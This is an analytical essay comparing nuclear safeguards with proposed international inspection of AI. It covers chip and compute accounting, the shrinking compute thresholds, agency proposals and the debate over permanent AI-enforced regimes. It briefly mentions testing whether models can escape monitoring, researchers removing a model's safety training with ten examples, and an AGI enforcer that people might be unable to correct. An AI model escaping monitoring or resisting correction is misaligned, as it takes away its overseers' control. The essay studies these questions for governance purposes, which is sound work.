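The ratings measure how soon somebody could start using each tool, not how much it would reveal. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting them. This takes little work and is useful, but it mostly produces leads that inspectors then have to follow up. The inventory list comes last in the table, although nuclear accounting would be impossible without it. Its low rating is entirely due to politics, since a company that runs a data centre already knows what hardware it has.

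Voluntary reporting may deserve better than its middling rating. The IAEA's scheme began in 1993, and the Additional Protocol made part of it mandatory in 1997, when governments already had some experience with the reports.

More broadly, Krawec advises combining different kinds of information, as the IAEA does with states' own reports, its inspectors' findings and everything it learns from other sources. In South Africa, inspectors could trust the figures for bomb material because two organisations had recorded the same transfers. AI developers already publish reports, and outsiders can check some of them against public information, but there is little measurement by outsiders inside the data centres.

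### Which methods exist

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, propose six "layers" of verification:

- security features built into AI chips, which could keep a protected log of what each chip did
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure things such as power use, to check that the declared work adds up to the total
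- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work by governments

They designed the layers so that each could detect a violation by itself. If each had a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. That leaves the three that depend on people, which may well fail together. Iraqi scientists insisted on taping their interviews with UN inspectors because they feared their own government, and people that frightened are unlikely to speak freely in interviews or become whistleblowers.

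Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggest using inspectors where the technology for verification doesn't exist yet. Nobody has built a chip that can securely report its location to a foreign government, for example, but inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They estimate that most of the methods they survey need years of research, but think governments could verify many agreements soon if they were willing to grant this kind of access.

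This is a good answer to the complaint that AI inspection has to wait for new inventions. It also means the earliest inspections would be among the most intrusive, because AI inspectors do not yet have instruments like those that let nuclear inspectors keep to a few fixed points. A government that wants to keep foreigners out of its data centres therefore has reason to pay for developing such instruments.

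Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are the furthest from ready. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in settings where nobody was trying to fool it. The H100 chip already contains counters that track its operations, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and the chip's owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure counter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

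Ansari asks only that hardware show evidence of tampering, which is all that an IAEA seal provides. Such hardware is easier to build than hardware nobody can break into, but somebody still has to visit and look at the seal.

In the autumn of 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal. Managed access in nuclear inspection protects secrets by limiting what inspectors see. Anthropic let METR see a great deal but limited what it could publish, so other companies and governments have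 to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence it found most informative.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further and announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. These arrangements resemble the nuclear powers' voluntary offers, since the company chooses to admit evaluators and no treaty obliges it to keep doing so.

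### How similar are the two cases?

| Feature | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips and chip-hours |
| Physical trace | Radiation, and particles that can remain for years | Electricity use and heat, which end when the chips stop |
| Facilities | Few that can make bomb material | Few very large data centres, many smaller ones |
| Civilian value | High, mostly without bomb-grade material | High, on the same chips that train the most dangerous models |
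| Ownership | States, or firms under close state control | Mostly private companies, which often rent chips to others |
| Copying | Impossible, since each bomb needs its own material | Easy for anyone who has the weights |

The American consultants' plan of 1946 depended on uranium being rarer than clay or iron. Chips are made from common materials, but very few factories can make the best ones, so for now chips are closer to uranium. Ansari warns that this may not last, because chips will become harder to count at the source as more countries learn to make advanced ones. Developing the secure counters may take at least as long as the time left.

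Inspectors would have less to find after an AI training run ends, because it leaves nothing like the uranium particles that survived the renovation of Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop. During the run, the computers use a lot of electricity, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But computers used for weather forecasting also give off heat, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

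Civilian use causes more trouble for AI inspectors than for nuclear ones. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, which is useless for a bomb without further enrichment. But the same AI chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Scher and Thiergart suggest something close to low-enriched fuel, in which inspectors could severely limit the data connections between small groups of chips. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not work efficiently together on a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and would not require inspectors to see any of the company's code.

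Where inspectors would have to go depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. The total was probably still below half with the AI laboratories within Google and Meta included, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Inspectors who visited only the best-known laboratories would miss most of the chips, though the leading developers' share is growing.

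The most serious difference is that a model's weights can be copied. If 8 kg of plutonium goes missing, the thief has enough for about one bomb, and inspectors may still recover it. Once someone has copied a model's weights, recovering one copy achieves nothing. AI inspectors therefore have to detect a violation before training ends, or keep the weights under guard afterwards. A 90-day training run gives them some time. But Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks it plausible that some dangerous steps in AI could take hours or even seconds, compared with the weeks a state needs to turn uranium into a bomb. He adds that the most dangerous activities may take months, and that nobody knows yet. If the shorter times are right, visits by inspectors would be too slow, and he suggests using AI systems that both sides trust as auditors.

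### Does AI have a significant quantity?

The IAEA's accounting is based on the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The number is partly a convention, but it reflects the physics of a bomb, which does not vary by country or year. Critics of AI inspection object that AI has no comparable threshold, because no known number of operations separates harmless models from dangerous ones.

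The evidence supports this objection. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In the first it learns to predict text, and in the second it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, came out of the first stage almost equally good at prediction. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. An inspector who measured only the first stage would have seen almost no difference between them. Baker and colleagues concede that even a perfect check that a model stayed under a limit on operations would not show that the limit reduces the danger.

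Defenders of inspection reply that chips can be counted even if capability cannot. In Ansari's summary of the argument, computing power is detectable because it needs buildings and electricity, excludable because governments can control who buys chips, and quantifiable because the number of operations gives at least a rough measure of capability. Training data and algorithms are much harder to detect, restrict or measure.

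On this view, chips resemble centrifuges more than plutonium. Like chips, centrifuges are not weapons themselves, but the 2015 agreement could limit Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges because the number determined roughly how long Iran would need to make bomb material. This argument works for AI only as long as a given number of chips corresponds to a fairly stable level of capability. Inspectors can see and count better centrifuges because they are new machines, whereas a better training method can be a software change on the same chips. If a similar change had made Iran's centrifuges six times more productive each year, its 5,060 machines would have done the work of about 180,000 after two years.

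### How fast the numbers shrink

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability fell about sixfold a year. The paper combines the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then compares their positions with the compute used to train them.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 2.8×10^24 in two years. Completing those operations in 90 days will require about 900 chips instead of 32,000. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the power needed falls from about 45 megawatts to just over one. A 45-megawatt site is hard to overlook, but many ordinary commercial buildings use a megawatt.

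The estimate is very uncertain. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that shared the same methods but differed in size. They had enough data on only three, all from Meta. These implied yearly gains by factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no gain) to 50.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips for 90 days, now | After one year | After two years |
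|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| 20 | 32,000 | 1,600 | 80 |
| 50 | 32,000 | 640 | 13 |

The rows for 20 and 50 should carry less weight because the authors distrust the family that produced them. But even a fourfold gain would bring the run within reach of many more organisations in two years. Newer chips are also faster than the H100, which lowers every figure in the table. However, the figures are for a rule-breaker with the best current methods, and leading companies guard those closely, so a secret project might be years behind.

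### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable anywhere, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. He was responding to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI that companies limit themselves according to how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

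When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, it described 10^26 FLOPs of training compute as a starting point for regulation. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, now says that a rule based on this number alone can miss powerful models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The recommendation is somewhat more credible because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which he thinks train less efficiently.

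Within a day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. The post singles out a proposal called Plan A, under which governments would monitor every large cluster of chips and developers would publish their improved methods. If small, unmonitored clusters can already train powerful models, publishing the methods helps whoever owns such a cluster. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and Nesov thinks its strongest ones probably used more than 10^26 operations.

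Nesov's distinction matters because a limit of 10^26 operations may still cover the best models of 2026, but it will not cover later models that are equally capable for long. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than Anthropic's recommended 10^25 in about 15 months.

A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models, because developers keep using more compute and even unremarkable models eventually exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Ansari cites researchers who want Europe to raise its threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic recommends 10^25 for its own industry. The researchers are reasonably worried about regulating too many ordinary models, and Anthropic is reasonably worried about missing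 efficient ones.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) avoids much of this problem by using the compute threshold only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. It proposes revising the threshold as the technology changes and combining it with other measures. That is sensible for a national regulator who can change a rule in a few months. A treaty would need a way to revise the threshold without renegotiating the whole agreement, and each reduction would mean asking states to open more sites than they had originally accepted.

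### Would inspection have to become more intrusive?

In the accounting example, with a limit of 10^26 operations, the company with 40,000 chips had to account for 20% of their time to rule out a forbidden run. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, reaching the same capability two years later would take roughly 1.9 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, and the company would have to account for nearly 98% of its chips' time. Inspectors would need to see almost all of the company's computing, rather than a few large jobs.

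Small errors in the accounts would become serious too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips do, with its purpose and chip-hours, and let auditors check the log. They think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for the method's intended purpose, which is to show how a company divides its computing between research and other uses. But in a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for nearly two runs of 10^26 operations every 90 days. After two years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, the same chips would be enough for about 67 runs of the same capability. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large reprocessing plants, where a 1% error can hide 33 significant quantities, but the size of a significant quantity doesn't shrink over time.

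Inspectors would also have to visit more places. Scher and Thiergart already warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could combine to carry out a large run, so even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. If 900 chips were enough, inspections could extend to universities and ordinary businesses. The Additional Protocol similarly expanded nuclear inspection from nuclear plants to private workshops. Its negotiators disagreed about what should happen when an owner refused.

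The alternative is to test the models themselves instead of relying on compute. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes to judge a model by its abilities, by whether it can escape monitoring, and by how much of the work of building new AI systems it does. This measures the danger much more directly than counting operations does. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes, the part of the business that companies most want to protect. But they could test only the models they know about, so somebody would still have to track chips to look for the others.

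Technology could make closer checks easier to accept. Baker and colleagues want devices that examine a company's computing and report only whether it broke the rules, so a foreign inspector never sees the code or the weights. Inspections could then be more thorough without revealing much more confidential information. But the devices exist mainly as designs, and each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with them.

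How far inspection has to spread also depends on the purpose of the agreement. If governments only want to slow the race between the leading developers, they can keep watching the largest training runs and let the threshold rise with them. Those runs still need enormous sites, so inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen places. Epoch AI finds that the record for the computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If governments want to keep a particular capability out of the wrong hands, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall every year and inspectors have to cover smaller and smaller sites. Nuclear safeguards also have this second purpose, but their threshold of 8 kg of plutonium has not had to fall in the same way.

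## 2023 to 2026: who would accept AI inspection and whether it should be permanent

Somebody would have to give inspectors the right to enter a data centre before they could count its chips or read its logs. Since 2023, companies, researchers and UN officials have suggested international bodies that could hold that right. Neither the United States nor China, which together have most of the world's AI computing power, has agreed to one.

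### From OpenAI's proposal to plans for an agency

In May 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, by three leaders of OpenAI, called for "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release their models, but only for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then enforce them. National governments would decide other questions, such as what an AI may say.

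OpenAI's leaders wrote that they did not propose stopping superintelligence altogether because the cost of building it falls every year. Stopping it would take something like global surveillance, they said, and even that might fail. Falling costs are also a problem for their plan, because the authority would have to keep lowering its threshold and watching more people.

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create it. The Pope also backed the idea. Critics replied that governments did not agree on the danger, that software, unlike uranium, is not a material, and that the IAEA had failed. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers that tests of new models will produce evidence about the danger, that training needs huge and visible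 installations, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases. National institutes would test leading models, share their results and agree on standards. The agency would then check, partly by remote monitoring, that companies followed the standards. Inspectors would visit data centres only in the last phase. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until more than a decade after it opened.

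To give states a reason to join, Belfield proposes a second agreement, under which members would sell large numbers of the most advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. He argues that states could not avoid this by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years and anyone who wants to compete has to keep buying new ones. He also thinks the supply of chips would be easier to control than that of nuclear material. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

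The plan assumes that the best AI will keep needing more computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved a lot. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations casts some doubt on that assumption. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. That would make it more like Euratom than the IAEA, except that the main rival would not be inspected.

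Later plans have gone further, in different directions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training a model above a set limit. Chips would have built-in caps, a register would track who owned them, and sellers would check their customers' identity. The caps would block the forbidden work itself, whereas an IAEA seal only shows that somebody has opened a container. If the caps held, governments would no longer face the delay that worried both Baruch and Begin, between discovering a violation and responding to it. But whoever set the caps would directly control other people's machines.

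*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes an IAEA-like body for nearly the opposite purpose, to make it safer for developing countries to use "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Secure chips would log large training runs, and the body would look more closely when the logs did not match the declared work. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also describes a 2025 plan by a writer named Robinson for the United States and China to start negotiating at once and set up a first agency by 2028. There is no sign that these negotiations have begun.

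### What governments have said

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The next day the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum for discussion (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

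In 1946 the United States, the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused to let a hostile majority run its industry. The United States now leads in AI and makes a similar objection itself. This hurts the prospects for an AI inspectorate, because the United States has the most AI development to inspect and the most chips to offer as a reward for accepting inspection.

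The American government does want to examine models, however. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so companies face checks by a single government under rules that outsiders cannot read.

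In May 2025 American lawmakers proposed that exported AI chips should be able to report their location. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had a hidden "back door". It cited claims that outsiders could track American chips and switch them off. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature, and nobody has published evidence that the H20 did.

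China's reaction shows that a government may distrust a chip that reports on its owner. Iraq had similar suspicions about UNSCOM's equipment, and some of them turned out to be right. But China was reacting to a feature that its rival alone might control, so the episode does not prove that it would refuse a device that both sides had designed and tested.

Three initiatives followed in November 2026. On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

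On the 23rd Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote while it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

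| Initiative | What outsiders would check | International right to enter data centres |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing | No |
| American framework | The US government examines leading models before release | No |
| Paris Call | Some outside testing of models | No |
| Guterres's framework | "Independent oversight", still undefined | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | "Independent checks", still undefined | None announced |

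Governments have therefore adopted nothing that includes inspection in the IAEA's sense. The two proposals that might include it depend on states that have shown little interest. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures that put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States and about 15% in China. If neither country took part, inspectors would miss roughly 90% of it. American companies that signed the Paris Call could open some of their sites, but they could also close them again.

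### Bostrom's argument for stronger control

Governments might change their minds if they thought the alternative was catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future technology could leave them little choice. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

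Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could ban physics research and confiscate glass and batteries, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret, people would hide the materials, and many cities would be destroyed. The American consultants had imagined a similar case in 1946, and Bostrom thinks humanity escaped it by luck.

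He then describes three features of the present world that would make such a technology disastrous. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every crime. No reliable body can make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Human motives vary so much that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, such a world will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it changes these conditions. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

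Bostrom finds that each milder remedy fails in some cases. Secrets get out, and controls on materials are useless if the materials are everywhere. Punishment will not deter everybody. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9%, the rest would still destroy about eight cities.

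So he concludes that a general defence needs preventive policing good enough to stop almost every such attempt. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. The defence also needs global governance strong enough to bind states, with inspections as intrusive as the danger requires. In his view, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy.

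Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also leaves the final judgement open, because surveillance could protect despots and a bad ideology could gain permanent control of a world government. But he worries about waiting, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

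The argument supports different measures for different dangers. If only a few states or companies can build the dangerous thing, as in a race to superintelligence, the world needs an agreement among them and a way to check compliance, but it does not need to monitor individuals. Bostrom's case for watching everybody applies only when small groups can do the damage. For AI, much therefore depends on how quickly the cost of a dangerous system falls. Inspectors can watch for a project that needs 32,000 chips without troubling ordinary people, but they cannot do so for one that needs only a downloaded file.

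### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would make the world less safe. They call this approach "nonproliferation" and include in it measures such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models.

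Critics of AI controls argue that enforcement would have to become harsher every year to achieve the same result, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that controls would reduce competition. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. And a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would have little else to protect it once somebody stole a model or a rival learned to train one.

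Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences in the places where attackers do harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying experts to find flaws in software, and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

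The sequel also compares AI with nuclear weapons. It argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military force, but that governments could at least partly enforce them because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI, in its view, has no such physical bottleneck, and public models are only months behind the best ones. Governments that tried to control AI anyway would have to restrict open-weight models, then approve each release, and perhaps control where researchers could travel. The next technology would bring demands for the same kinds of restrictions.

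Their comparison is too simple in two places. Belfield's figures suggest that the supply of advanced chips is, if anything, a narrower bottleneck than the supply of nuclear equipment. It limits who can train the next leading model, but not who can run a copy of the last one. They are right that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but inspectors needed much wider powers after Iraq, and many states still have not granted those powers.

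Bostrom has a good reply to the case for resilience. A hospital can repair its computers after an attack and be better prepared for the next one, but a city cannot recover from a nuclear explosion in the same way. Some technologies may also favour the attacker however much the defender spends. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that some of their own measures, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make one harder to control. They still cautiously recommend those measures because they are more worried about what people will do with AI.

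They reply to Bostrom that nobody can calculate the chance of such a catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to work from. Experts' estimates therefore differ enormously. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and should prefer measures that help even if its assumptions are wrong. The reply is persuasive against universal surveillance, which would do great harm if the danger never came. It is less persuasive against pre-release tests of a few leading models, which would do much less harm. Even the sequel says that such tests, done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

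Resilience also has a practical weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It depends on legislators, hospitals, utilities and many government agencies all doing their jobs well, which is harder than dealing with a handful of companies. The American government has so far done little of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

The two sides' practical recommendations overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom also advises starting with partial measures, including closer tracking of biological materials and better channels for whistleblowers. Governments could adopt most of these without deciding which side is right about his urn argument.

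### From licensed plants to ordinary users

Nuclear inspectors mostly deal with governments and with plants that governments already license. The most private places they visit are sites like machine shops, and few people own one that makes centrifuge parts. Belfield wants AI inspectors to be equally selective, concentrating on the five to ten largest companies. He and his co-authors estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are relevant.

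That would be enough to monitor the next big training run, but much misuse of AI happens on a smaller scale. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20. By 2025 Hugging Face offered more than two million public models, and free software lets people run smaller ones on their own computers. To police small-scale misuse, a government would have to monitor individuals or require their computers to send it records of what they do. The threshold protects ordinary users only as long as the purpose of inspection stays narrow.

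Consent would also work differently for AI chips than for nuclear sites. A state that accepts nuclear inspection can debate the agreement in parliament and write safeguards for its citizens into law. In the United States, the owner of a workshop can turn IAEA inspectors away until a judge issues a warrant. Gomes proposes secure chips that check in at regular intervals and lose some abilities if they fail to. The owner of a chip that reports automatically has no such chance to refuse. Lawmakers could restore part of the protection by requiring a court order to read the detailed records, but they would have to do so before the chips went on sale.

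A chip that reported only whether a training run stayed below the limit would protect its owner's secrets, but the owner could still lose the use of the chip. Gomes warns that governments could use the controls to watch legitimate research, hurt a favoured company's competitors or deny computing power to political opponents.

Poorer countries have a similar worry. Under Belfield's chips agreement, a state without the right rules could not import the best chips, and he accepts that critics will call this unfair in the same way as the NPT. A country with no chip industry that has to accept monitoring to buy any chips could repeat Homi Bhabha's 1956 objection. Gomes suggests letting regional bodies such as the African Union do the checking, which would at least give such countries some control over it.

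### What happens when a state wants to leave

A state can leave the NPT with three months' notice and keep the plants it has built, as North Korea did with a working reactor. Under some plans for AI, leaving would be much harder. Suppose a country's chips needed a new licence from an international body every 90 days. If the country withdrew, its chips would slow down or stop within three months without anyone having to collect them, unless its engineers could remove the licensing control or make their own chips.

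Advanced AI could make the rules themselves much more durable. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could write a constitution for an institution and train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. They would then give the AGI the power to do so.

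*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains why such an institution might last. Human institutions change because leaders die, their successors want different things, officials bend the rules and subjects rebel. A digital system does not age, and its operators can keep exact copies in many places, correct errors in them, and use an early copy to check whether later ones have drifted from the original goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it would be technically possible for it to pursue the same aims for millions of years. They do not recommend doing this.

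A small change in an institution's yearly risk of collapse makes a large difference over time. With a 1% risk each year, an institution has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. If AI enforcement cut the yearly risk to 0.001%, that chance would be 99.9%. These figures are invented, and the calculation is the same for good and bad institutions.

The argument also assumes that engineers can make an AI reliably pursue the goal they give it, which nobody can do today. If engineers built the enforcer before they could do this, it might misinterpret the agreement, and people might be unable to correct it.

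### Would removing the exit help?

A permanent regime would prevent states from building up their capacity under the rules and then withdrawing. But the right to withdraw was only part of the problem with North Korea, because the Security Council would not punish it even while it was still in the treaty. An AI enforcer might have acted, since it would not have needed to persuade China or wait for a vote.

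An enforcer that never hesitated would also be dangerous. Governments' reluctance to enforce a rule sometimes protects a violator, as it did North Korea, but it can also protect people from a bad rule. Officials may refuse to carry out an order they think is wrong, or allies may withdraw their support. Without this protection, states might have no lawful or practical way out of an unjust arrangement.

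Iraq after 1991 is the closest historical case. It could not end its inspections by giving notice. It had earned much of the suspicion against it, but it also had real grievances, including the American spying. Iraq's leaders could still expel inspectors and hide documents, but under an enforcer like the one in Forethought's example, they might have been unable to resist, whether their reasons were good or bad.

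Gomes proposes an intermediate design in which several parties would have to authorise any restriction on a chip, as two officers must agree before launching a nuclear weapon. Every action would be recorded for independent auditors to check, and civil-society groups would have seats on the supervising body. The rules would expire unless members renewed them. These protections would make abuse harder, unless the main powers colluded.

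Expiry dates also carry a risk, because an AI company or state could wait for the limits to end, as critics of the 2015 nuclear agreement feared Iran would. But a long-lasting rule is less useful for AI than for plutonium. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls sixfold a year, any fixed limit on computing power will be out of date within a year or two, so members would have to meet regularly to revise it anyway. They could vote on renewing the inspectors' powers at the same meetings.

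Members would still have to choose a voting rule for renewal. If renewal had to be unanimous, any member could end the system by refusing. Under majority rule, inspections could continue in a minority of countries that wanted to leave. Gromyko rejected the American plan in 1947 for much the same reason.
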